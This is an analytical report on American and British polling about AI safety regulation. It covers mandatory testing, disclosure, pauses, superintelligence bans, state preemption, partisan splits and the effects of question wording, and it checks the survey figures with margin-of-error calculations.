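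In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% opposed it. This is some of the best evidence that safety standards are popular, because the question includes a drawback and Quinnipiac's interviewers call random phone numbers instead of using an opt-in panel. Some people may still find it awkward to tell a live interviewer that they oppose safety standards.

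Gallup also found that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup didn't explore which rules people had in mind. Gallup did ask who should run safety tests before release, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. Respondents could again choose several answers, so many presumably want more than one set of testers.

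### Outside review and published results

Independent review would require a developer to let outside evaluators examine a model before deployment. The evaluators need enough access to test the model in ways ordinary users can't, such as with its safeguards off. A disclosure rule would require the developer to publish its safety test results. Disclosure alone is the milder measure, since a company could publish an alarming result and release the model anyway, though it would then have to answer to customers, journalists and legislators who had read the result.

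Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults that the company paid for itself and ran on June 18–19. Eighty-nine percent supported making companies disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported independent review of those systems before deployment. About 55% strongly supported disclosure and 53% review.

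The near-identical results suggest that respondents were endorsing safety checks in general and gave little thought to the difference between publishing a result and submitting to outside review. The answer choices also raised the totals, because Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) let people only support or oppose each rule, strongly or otherwise, with no neutral or "not sure" option. Adults under 30 were more likely to oppose independent review than those 65 and over (16% compared with 6%).

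Quinnipiac's March poll also found that 76% of respondents think businesses aren't doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Respondents could have been thinking of a bank's chatbot or an AI lab's test results, so the finding is only loosely related to disclosure by frontier developers.

### Power to block a model

Verasight also asked about letting the federal government keep an AI system off the market "if it is found to pose a risk." Eighty percent supported this, including 45% who strongly supported it, and about one in five opposed it. (Verasight has also published total support as 81%.) Support was about nine points lower than for disclosure or review.

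In the same survey, however, only 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety. Fifteen percent preferred the companies and 35% weren't sure. The gap between 80% and 49% looks like a contradiction, but it comes mostly from the "not sure" option, which the question on blocking didn't have. Among people who picked a side, the share choosing the government was

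49 / (49 + 15) = 0.77, or 77%

which is close to the 80% who supported a power to block. Perhaps a third of the public has no firm view on whether officials should be able to overrule a developer, and the 80% figure conceals them.

### Why 58% and 89% can both be right

In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 58% of Americans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). That is 31 points below Verasight's figure for disclosure or independent review.

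The word "strictly" explains part of the difference. YouGov (2026) found in spring 2026 that 48% of adult citizens wanted AI much more regulated and another 27% wanted it somewhat more regulated. Someone in the second group could easily support a published test report but reject strict regulation. The Massachusetts question also covered all AI, including spell checkers and film recommendations, while Verasight asked only about the most powerful systems.

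Support also tends to fall when a question puts the government in charge. Gallup found that independent experts were 24 points more popular than the government as testers, and Verasight's least popular rule was the one that gave power to the federal government. When Demand Progress asked adults in September 2025 to choose between more government oversight and faster AI progress, 54% chose oversight, 23% chose speed and 23% were unsure. Far more people, 80%, told Gallup they would keep safety rules even if that meant slower progress. Gallup's question mentioned safety and data security, which few people oppose, while Demand Progress's mentioned only oversight.

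The 14 months between the Massachusetts and Verasight polls probably explain little of the difference between their results. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough rose by only five points between April 2025 and March 2026.

A modest majority wants strict government regulation of AI in general, and many others want basic safety checks on powerful models but not necessarily strict regulation. Citing the 89% as support for a demanding licensing regime therefore overstates the case, as does citing the 58% as evidence that the public is split on safety tests.

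### Who should write the rules

Fox News has asked about responsibility for regulation twice, and both times the technology industry came out slightly ahead of any single branch or level of government. In the newer poll, reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), voters rated each body separately. The table compares both polls with the other surveys.

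| Poll | What respondents had to do | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Say who should write rules, with several answers allowed | 54% | 53% jointly, 16% each for itself |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Pick one regulator | States 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | 28% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Say which level of government should lead | Federal 52%, states 15% | Not offered |
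| Balara (Fox News), May 2026 | Say who should have "a great deal" of responsibility | Federal 51%, states 39% | 54% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Say who should have the final say in a dispute | 49% | 15% |

In Fox's December poll, the states, Congress and the president together drew 61%. Industry, at 28%, was the top single answer only because Fox listed those three parts of government separately.

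Many Americans seem to want AI companies involved in writing the rules, but few want them to make the final decisions. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, adults asked who should determine how advanced AI develops ranked technology companies fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations.

People can want the government to regulate AI without expecting it to do so well. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that in May 2026, two-thirds also doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately. This doubt may be one reason independent experts poll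 so well.

### State laws

Preemption would stop states from making their own AI laws. Supporters say companies can't build a product to satisfy 50 different rulebooks, and opponents say Congress has put nothing in place of the state laws. Eichen and colleagues recount that in the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. By November, Republicans were trying to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill.

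The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found very little support for barring states from regulating AI. Of 1,007 likely voters on opt-in panels, 16% said states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 50% said states should be allowed to until Congress passes federal legislation, and 20% said states should set their own rules with no time limit. The other 14% were unsure. Among Republicans, only 20% wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

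The institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% want states to keep it only until Congress acts. Together with the 16%, they make up 66% who seem willing to see state regulation end at some point. The poll is strong evidence that Americans oppose preemption without a federal law, but much weaker evidence that they oppose preemption with one.

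Demand Progress asked likely voters about the second situation in November 2025. Fifty-three percent wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, while 34% wanted a single national standard that states couldn't exceed. This is hard to reconcile with the 66%, but part of the explanation is that the AI Policy Institute didn't offer a federal minimum that states could add to. Demand Progress's respondents had also just answered several questions that presented preemption as a Republican plan to slip a policy into a military funding bill, which may have turned some of them against it. The topline results for this question include only 1,529 of the 2,257 respondents, with no explanation of what happened to the rest.

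A Demand Progress poll that offered no middle option found 52% in favor of letting states make their own AI laws and 35% against. Few Americans want to bar state laws outright when the alternative is to wait for Congress, but opinion on what should happen after Congress acts depends on the choices in the question.

### Where agreement between the parties ends

Republicans usually dislike regulation but make an exception for AI. In Demand Progress's November poll, 61% of Republicans worried that the government would regulate business too much. On AI, only 24% worried about too much regulation, while 62% worried about too little. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found almost no gap between the parties on specific safety rules. The gap is wider on questions about the role of government.

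| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose test results (Verasight) | 90% | 88% | 2 |
| Let the government block a risky system (Verasight) | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| Independent review before deployment (Verasight) | 91% | 87% | 4 |
| National safety standards before release (Demand Progress) | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
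| Strict government regulation (Eichen and colleagues) | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Government has done too little, summer 2026 (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Let states add to a federal standard (Demand Progress) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

Annenberg asked people to judge a government that Republicans run, so some of the 22-point partisan gap probably reflects loyalty to the president or dislike of him. Still, most Republicans said the government had done too little. Republicans leaned the opposite way from Democrats on state laws, and 46% of Republicans preferred a single national standard.

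AP-NORC's September 2026 poll asked what the government's priorities on AI should be. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, workers and innovation. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with other countries, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

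The parties also differ over working with other countries. In the May Fox poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet in Gallup's survey, only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to develop AI on its own. Many Republicans may want to build AI with allies but not regulate it with them, though the difference could also arise because Gallup offered more options than Fox did.

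Republicans and Democrats might stop agreeing on safety rules if their leaders took opposite sides. Verasight told half its sample that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had. Republican support was 59% without Sanders' name and 48% with it. Public ownership is a more partisan idea than a safety test, so the effect on support for testing could well be smaller.

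### What the questions leave open

A law has to define which models it covers, but the poll questions mostly left this vague. Quinnipiac asked about "companies that are developing AI systems," which includes a startup selling a scheduling assistant. Verasight and Demand Progress limited their questions to the "most powerful" or "advanced" systems without defining either term. Legislators could define coverage by training compute, developer revenue or model capabilities, and each choice would exempt different companies. Rules that apply before release also don't cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

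None of the questions on testing or review covered who would pay. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to please them. If taxpayers pay, the testing office has to compete with other programs for funding. Costs that a large company would hardly notice could also keep a small one out of the market. Verasight found some public suspicion of the industry's motives, with 43% of respondents thinking that AI companies' own proposals for regulation were designed primarily to benefit the companies and 9% thinking they were designed to protect the public. On liability for harm, Demand Progress found 59% in favor of letting people sue over faulty AI recommendations and 20% in favor of shielding the companies, but the option to shield them mentioned chemical and biological weapons, which probably reduced support for it.

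The polls are least specific about what should happen when a model is found to be dangerous. Verasight asked about letting the government block a system "found to pose a risk," but didn't tell respondents who would judge the risk, how serious it had to be, or whether the company could appeal. The threshold matters because every useful model poses some risk. Verasight also didn't tell them what would happen if the danger were discovered after release, when a company could still switch off a chatbot on its own servers but couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded.

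A strict version of the rule requiring proof of safety, which 76% supported, could halt frontier releases because nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. Most of those supporters probably didn't intend a halt, since only 30% of adults chose one when Quinnipiac offered it.

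## What do people in Britain want, and how do they differ from Americans?

British and American polls have similar results. More than 80% of Britons favor mandatory safety tests, and a smaller majority would slow AI down. In a poll commissioned by a campaign group, 60% would ban smarter-than-human AI. When a government survey asked the same questions in both countries in October 2023, British and American answers were only three and six points apart. British researchers have asked less than American pollsters about the pace of AI and more about who should regulate it.

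### Slowing down

The most direct British polling question about the pace of AI development is now three years old. YouGov asked it on October 18–19, 2023, for the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 57% supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities, while 24% opposed it. Only 8% opposed a global watchdog for AI, and the same share disagreed that companies should have to register large training runs (the long computations that produce new models). Respondents therefore distinguished between the proposals, and more of them objected to a slowdown than to either of the other two.

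In the same poll, 74% agreed that public policy should try to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities. Doing that would probably require slowing the increase in capabilities, yet at least 17% of respondents supported the goal without supporting the slowdown. "Superhuman" is a more alarming word than "capabilities," which may explain part of the gap.

In late 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, polled 1,928 UK adults about regulation alone. Parker (2025), an associate director of the institute, reports in *Great (public) expectations* that 89% agreed that companies shouldn't roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down." Some people agree with any statement they're given, as the reversed question in the American AIMS survey showed. But only 38% of the British sample agreed with a second statement,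 that it was important to keep up with other countries on AI if that meant lighter rules. So at least 51% (89 minus 38) agreed with the first statement but not the second, and they can't have been agreeing with everything.

The 89% figure is about rollout, though. A developer could obey such a rule and still train new models as fast as before, as long as it didn't release them.

A complete halt is less popular. In a British survey published by the polling firm Public First in June 2024, a ban on new AI research was the only one of several AI policies that more people called a bad idea than a good one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes data-driven technology, sponsored the survey. The ban was much broader than a pause on frontier models. Taken literally, it would stop a hospital team from improving software that reads scans. Britons might reject that and still accept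 a pause limited to the most capable models.

A later ControlAI poll comes closer to measuring support for a pause, but its wording is ambiguous. YouGov interviewed 2,344 UK adults on January 16–17, 2025, and ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favored "halting the quick development of superintelligence." That could mean stopping development completely or only slowing it down. The summary doesn't give the exact question, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many Britons want a pause.

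Elena Simperl, who directs the Institute for Artificial Intelligence at King's College London, said the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better (Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). She was commenting on a study for which Opinium polled 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April 2026. Seven in ten worried about AI's economic impact, six in ten expected it to eliminate more jobs than it creates, and half expected the effect to be worse than a normal recession (King's College London, *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work*, 2026).

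People with those expectations might want AI to be managed better or might want less of it, and the results don't show which. Other answers in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) fit poorly with Simperl's reading, as 48% said they would rather avoid AI and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. In 2023, when YouGov asked directly about a slowdown, supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

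Diffusion, a group that tests messages about AI on voters, makes a narrower claim. Its *UK Compass*, based on YouGov interviews with 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, concludes that the public is worried about AI and wants it controlled. *UK AI Compass*, a shorter presentation of the same work, adds that the country "isn't asking anyone to stop." This fits the other polls better, since Public First's respondents rejected a research ban and only 30% of Quinnipiac's US respondents chose to stop development when they could also choose a slowdown. Britons could oppose a stop and still want AI to go slower.

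### Superintelligence

In ControlAI's January 2025 poll, 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and 63% supported prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve, or repeatedly redesign itself to become more capable. Seventy-five percent supported prohibiting AI that could break out of the environment in which its developers run it. This last ban was probably the most popular because escaping is bad behavior in any system, whereas a very intelligent system might also cure diseases.

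In October 2023, 60% had also supported an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. The matching figures don't prove that opinion stayed the same, because a treaty, unlike a national ban, would bind foreign competitors. But they give campaigners little basis for claiming that support for a ban was growing. In the same October poll, 74% wanted to keep AI from becoming superhuman quickly and 60% wanted to prevent it from ever becoming superhuman, so roughly one respondent in seven seems to have objected mainly to the speed.

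Support for the treaty was 60% among people who had voted to remain in the European Union and 69% among those who had voted to leave. ControlAI presents this as proof of consensus across the Brexit divide, which it is. But overall support was 60%, so it must have been lower among people who hadn't voted in the 2016 referendum, many of whom were too young at the time.

Public First asked UK adults whether creating superintelligence was a good idea, and only 21% said it was. The other 79% includes people who were unsure, so not all of them opposed it. The poll's sponsor promotes new technology and had no obvious reason to make superintelligence look unpopular, which makes the low figure more credible.

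However, 40% of adults in the same survey were unaware that leading AI labs were trying to create superintelligence. Some respondents therefore probably had no real opinion about banning it when they answered, and the size of the majority for a ban could change as people learn more. The 40% figure is from 2024, and public warnings by AI executives in September 2026 have probably reduced it.

Worry about an AI catastrophe is common in Britain, though mostly moderate. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults in December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, with 29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned. Another 20% were not very concerned or not concerned at all. YouGov ran this poll for itself, so it provides a check on the polls the firm runs for campaigners.

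### Who should regulate AI, and with what powers?

The best British evidence comes from two random-sample surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The first, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), covers more than 4,000 adults. Interviewing began in November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it recorded attitudes from before most people had used a chatbot. The second, *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), asked again about six of the original uses of AI and added two new uses. The researchers also deliberately included people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people, whom surveys tend to miss.

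Between the two surveys, the share of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) puts the second sample at 3,513 UK residents. For simple random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the change would be

1.96 × √( 0.62 × 0.38 / 4,000 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513 ) = 0.021, or about 2.1 points

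Even if weighting and other design features doubled the variance, the margin of error would be only 3 points, and the rise is well above that.

Modhvadia notes in *How do people feel about AI?* that the first survey covered Great Britain, while the second covered the whole United Kingdom, including Northern Ireland. This change can't explain the rise, because Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK population. Even if everyone there had said yes, the total would have gone up by about one point.

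The question measured comfort rather than support for a law, but NatCen, the research organization whose random-sample panel supplied the second survey's respondents, summarized the result as 72% supporting laws on AI use. A person might feel more comfortable with AI under a law and still think the law too expensive, while someone already at ease with AI might want a law to protect other people. In the same survey, 65% said a right to appeal to a human against an AI decision would increase their comfort, and 61% said the same about information on how AI makes decisions. These protections suit an AI system that screens loan applications better than a frontier model, and many of the survey's other questions were about specific uses such as driverless cars.

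Britons also prefer an independent regulator to make sure people use AI safely. In the first survey, 41% chose one, and in the second, 58% did. NatCen found that people aged 18 to 44 leaned toward oversight by the companies, whereas those aged 55 and over preferred the government or an independent regulator. The younger people who use AI most therefore seem more willing to let developers check themselves.

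In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll from late 2025, 89% said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and 1% said it was not at all important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported this as 89% support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. But respondents were rating the importance of independence, not choosing who should oversee AI. When NatCen's panel chose among possible overseers, 58% picked an independent regulator. That 58% is a better guide to how many people prefer an independent regulator, though the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll shows that almost nobody objects to independent regulation.

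The British public supports powers to stop harmful systems at least as much as it supports the regulator. In the second Ada–Turing survey, 88% thought it important that government or regulators can stop an AI product that causes serious harm, according to National Technology's *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI*. In the late-2025 poll, 89% wanted officials to be able to halt the use and distribution of AI tools that they find to cause harm, and 85% wanted them to be able to remove such tools from public access.

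All three questions assumed that someone had already found harm, so the near-unanimity is unsurprising. A regulator of frontier models would face a harder decision, because it might have to block a model before anyone was hurt, based on tests that the developer disputed. YouGov came closer to that situation in its October 2023 poll for ControlAI, which found 70% support for a power to prohibit the release of AI models.

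### Do campaign groups get different answers?

Britons and Americans differ little on the questions asked in both countries. The table shows the Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 results, as Parker reports them, alongside YouGov's January 2025 results for ControlAI.

| Subject | Parker (Ada Lovelace Institute, late 2025) | ControlAI (YouGov, January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety before release | 89% want no rollout until products are proved safe | 87% support a safety regime for AI development |
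| Mandatory safety testing | 82% | 82% want a government institute to test advanced models |
| Regulator | 89% call independent regulation important | 74% would make the government's AI institute a regulator |
| Licenses for developers | n/a | 71% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | n/a | 76% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | n/a | 60% |
| Restricting some uses on ethical or social grounds | Almost three-quarters | n/a |
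| Keeping up with other countries under lighter rules | 38% | n/a |

The British polls differ mainly in what they ask about. ControlAI concentrated on the measures it campaigns for, most of which target a few companies training very large models. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about products and services that ordinary people encounter, and included a statement in favor of lighter rules. Government surveys are broader still. The fourth edition of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), covers data as well as AI. Its more than 5,000 respondents across the four nations of the United Kingdom were split on whether AI would have a positive or negative impact on society, according to Trendall (2024) in *DSIT survey on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'*. A reader who saw only campaign polls would learn that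 Britons want superintelligence banned, but might miss how many are unsure whether AI is good overall.

Campaign groups also decide how to describe the results. ControlAI's 2023 summary reports majorities for every regulation the poll proposed and calls this a mandate. It also gives opposition figures for several proposals, and "don't know" figures of 18% and 20% for two technical ones. The 2025 summary gives only support figures, which are harder to interpret alone. For example, 60% support for a ban would be a stronger result with 10% opposed than with 35% opposed.

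The Ada Lovelace Institute isn't neutral either. Parker cites its poll in an article arguing for binding rules, and sometimes picks the figure that best supports that argument. For example, Parker reports that less than a quarter of people disagreed that the government should prioritize British AI companies, even if that means using less powerful products, but not how many agreed. If many people chose a neutral answer, supporters could be well short of a majority. The institute's long-running work with the Turing Institute is more reliable because the researchers drew random samples and published the results in full reports.

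Polls by organizations that want more AI in use provide a useful check. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former prime minister, argues for rapid adoption, yet nearly twice as many people in its poll saw AI mainly as an economic risk (38%) as saw it as an opportunity (20%), according to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK's 'superpower' ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*. Ipsos interviewed 3,727 UK adults from its random-sample panel between May 30 and June 4, 2025, for the institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*. In Public First's poll, which also had a pro-technology sponsor, majorities supported labeling AI content, making AI companies legally liable and requiring them to disclose information about their models.

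But when Public First asked people to choose, 39% preferred British leadership in AI and 43% preferred responsible development. This is a much more even division than the 89% to 38% contrast in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll. Technological leadership is a more attractive goal than "keeping up with other countries" under "lighter rules". Britons do prefer caution, but that preference can be much weaker when a question offers an attractive alternative.

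### What British law requires

At the end of 2025, Britain had no law written specifically for frontier models. Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models," but Parker notes that 18 months later the government had not proposed a bill.

In early December 2025, Liz Kendall, then the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill" and that she preferred to identify particular areas that needed regulation. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) describes this as effectively dismissing an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future. A short law covering only the largest developers, as the manifesto promised, wouldn't strictly be all-encompassing,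 so Kendall's statement didn't rule one out or commit the government to it.

Frontier developers do submit models for testing in Britain, to the government's AI Security Institute. It was set up as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the government's first international AI safety summit in 2023. A guest commentary for RUSI, a defense and security think tank, notes that this testing is voluntary. The commentary argues for banning superintelligence on British soil, but its description of the institute doesn't depend on that view. In ControlAI's poll, 82% wanted the institute's testing of advanced models to be mandatory, and 74% wanted the institute to become a regulator.

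Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, from the summer of 2026, refers to a new prime minister arriving in office. Kendall's position was that of the previous government under Keir Starmer, who had said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. The new government may not hold the same position.

Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on UK public policy, told CIR Magazine that there was "a major misalignment" between the public and the government on AI regulation. The poll figures support her claim on testing, since 82% wanted it to be mandatory and the law left it voluntary. They don't show that people would vote against a government for leaving the law unchanged, because someone can strongly favor a rule and still vote based on the cost of living.

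### The government and the technology companies

In the Ada Lovelace Institute's late-2025 poll, 84% of Britons were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. The pollsters described this concern and asked whether people shared it, which tends to raise the figure. Even so, 84% is high enough to cast doubt on any arrangement in which ministers and developers settle safety standards privately. The concern also helps explain why people want a regulator independent of both.

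The people who felt least able to influence how Britain governs AI also expected to suffer most from AI. Parker lists older people, those without higher education and those with less digital confidence. A developer that judged public acceptance by its keenest customers' reactions would miss all three groups.

Figures for trust in the companies vary widely with the question. In the same poll, 51% said they didn't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. The question explicitly included social media firms, so some answers may reflect feelings about Facebook more than about frontier developers. In YouGov's October 2023 poll for ControlAI, only 12% trusted technology chief executives to make decisions about AI in the public interest. But in the British government's survey that month, 42% trusted technology companies to make sure their AI was safe.

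Those two results are 30 points apart, more than any plausible error in either sample could explain, but the questions were about different things. A company can have a commercial reason to make a product safe even if its chief executive doesn't care about the public interest, just as an airline has a reason to avoid crashes. It is also easier to distrust an individual billionaire than a whole industry. The 12% better measures goodwill toward AI's leaders, while the 42% is more relevant to whether people think companies can manage safety themselves.

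Distrust of technology chief executives is common across parties. ControlAI reports that 78% of Conservative voters, 81% of Labour voters and 83% of Liberal Democrat voters have little or no trust in them. More recently, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that three in five Britons did not like the big AI companies.

The Tony Blair Institute's survey identified lack of trust as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. Jakob Mökander, the institute's director of science and technology policy, told Computing that Britain wouldn't become an "AI superpower" without broad public trust. Parker, whose organization has different goals for AI policy, agrees that distrust slows adoption and proposes regulation as the solution.

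### Is Britain becoming more worried?

The share of UK adults who think AI has more risks than benefits seems to have risen slightly. It was 52% in June 2026, when Deltapoll interviewed 2,055 adults for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), compared with 48% in October 2023. If the earlier sample was about the same size, the margin of error on the change is roughly 3 points for simple random samples and closer to 4 after weighting, so the rise is about as large as chance alone could produce.

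Other pollsters also report growing worry. In September 2026, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. That month Ipsos (2026) announced that British anxiety about technology had reached record levels, though technology includes much more than AI. These reports and the King's College London poll are stronger evidence of a real increase than the four-point change alone, but none of them shows that support for a pause has risen.

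People in Britain worry mostly about ordinary harms from AI. In an Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey of adults on June 3–28, 2026, 81% said AI could make it difficult to tell whether news or information was fake, 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent, and 63% mentioned cybercrime. Some saw benefits, with 29% saying AI could improve their access to learning and 25% that it could make their job easier, but 41% said it couldn't have any positive impact on their lives. As with American worries about misuse, these fears don't necessarily mean people support a pause.

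A random-sample poll suggests that the high level of concern isn't a product of opt-in panels. Verian's *nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026) reports that 75% of adults were very or fairly concerned about people using AI irresponsibly. The firm interviewed 1,427 members of its panel on December 12–15, 2025. Only 24% of the panelists it invited took part (Verian method statement, 2026), so those who answered might still differ from those who didn't. In the same month, YouGov also found 75% concerned about a threat to humanity. The two questions differ, so the polls can't confirm each other's exact figures, but both found about three-quarters of the public worried about some serious harm.

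### Comparing Britain with the United States

Gaps between unrelated British and American polls may not reflect differences between the two countries. In YouGov's British poll, 29% were very concerned that AI could threaten humanity, while 38% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about a threat to human survival. This nine-point gap is larger than sampling error, but Quinnipiac interviewed by phone and YouGov online, the wording differed, and the American interviews took place nine months later, after the security breaches and resignations of summer 2026. Total concern was almost the same, at 75% in Britain and 73% in the United States.

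Even a single pollster may ask Britons and Americans different questions. In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether that possibility was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect." Its American surveys ask whether people are concerned about AI ending humanity, which measures worry rather than perceived likelihood. Likewise, the 64% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast can't be compared with the 57% of Britons who supported a slowdown in 2023.

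The British government's October 2023 survey avoids this problem because people in both countries answered the same questions. According to figures from Dreksler and colleagues, 42% of Britons trusted technology companies on safety, compared with 48% of Americans. Britons were slightly more likely to want independent experts to test powerful AI, by 76% to 73%.

Whether these differences exceed sampling error depends on the number of people interviewed. For two samples, the margin on a difference is

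margin = 1.96 × √( p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂ )

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares in each country and *n₁* and *n₂* are the sample sizes. With 1,000 people in each country, a common size for international surveys, the margin is 4.4 points for the trust question and 3.8 points for the testing question. On that assumption, the six-point gap in trust is larger than sampling error and the three-point gap in testing isn't. Each country would need about 1,620 respondents before a three-point gap on testing cleared the margin. If weighting cost as much precision as it did in AP-NORC's poll, the margin on trust would rise to about six points, and that gap too would be borderline.

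Americans were probably somewhat more willing than Britons to trust technology companies in 2023, but there is no good evidence that they differed on independent testing. The difference in trust may have changed since then, given how much has happened to the companies involved.

Party politics might be a bigger source of difference. In the United States, fear of AI has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

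British polls have shown no comparable split, but they have mostly measured attitudes to regulation, on which Americans of both parties also agree. NatCen found that about seven in ten people would be more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulations, and that people across the political spectrum held this view. In ControlAI's 2023 poll, more than 70% of Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat voters alike wanted to prevent AI from rapidly becoming superhuman. American liberals and conservatives were still only three points apart that year, so the poll can't show whether British voters have since divided as Americans have.

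## Does the answer change with the wording of the question?

When two polls disagree, wording is only one possible cause, because their samples, dates and preceding questions usually differ too. A split-ballot experiment isolates the effect of wording by randomly dividing one sample into groups and asking each group a different version of the question. Any difference in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

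### The same pause in different words

On April 3, 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they supported one. YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity," but gave no argument against a pause. Sixty-nine percent supported the pause, 13% opposed it and 18% weren't sure.

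YouGov then tested whether the one-sided wording had produced that majority. Between April 7 and 11 it polled 1,000 adult citizens and randomly gave each one of three questions. With no argument on either side, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. With the original wording, the figures were 61% and 19%. The last version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research. In response to that version, 60% supported a pause and 20% opposed it.

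YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested." But the experiment was too small to detect anything except a large effect. About 333 people answered each version, so the margin of error on the difference between the lowest and highest results was

1.96 × √( 0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333 ) = 0.075, or about 7.5 points

The observed difference was four points, but adding the technology leaders' argument might have had no effect, or it might have raised support by as much as 11 points.

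Support for a pause also fell from 69% to 61% between two polls that worded the question identically and were taken about a week apart. Chance would explain a drop of only about five points. YouGov points out that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release, when the news was fresh. The second poll also excluded non-citizens and asked different questions beforehand. Its respondents had just rated nine possible causes of human extinction, including AI, which if anything should have made a pause more popular.

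Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version of the question later that month. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and it let them answer that they were neutral. Support dropped to 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. The neutral option accounts for part of the drop. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 75% in YouGov's version with both arguments. The remaining eight-point difference could come from the milder wording or from the sample, which Rethink Priorities recruited on a different platform.

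Differences in wording don't explain every gap between two pollsters. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found 55% in favor of a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 41% against. Rethink Priorities asked nearly the same question three months later and found 70% in favor and 21% against.

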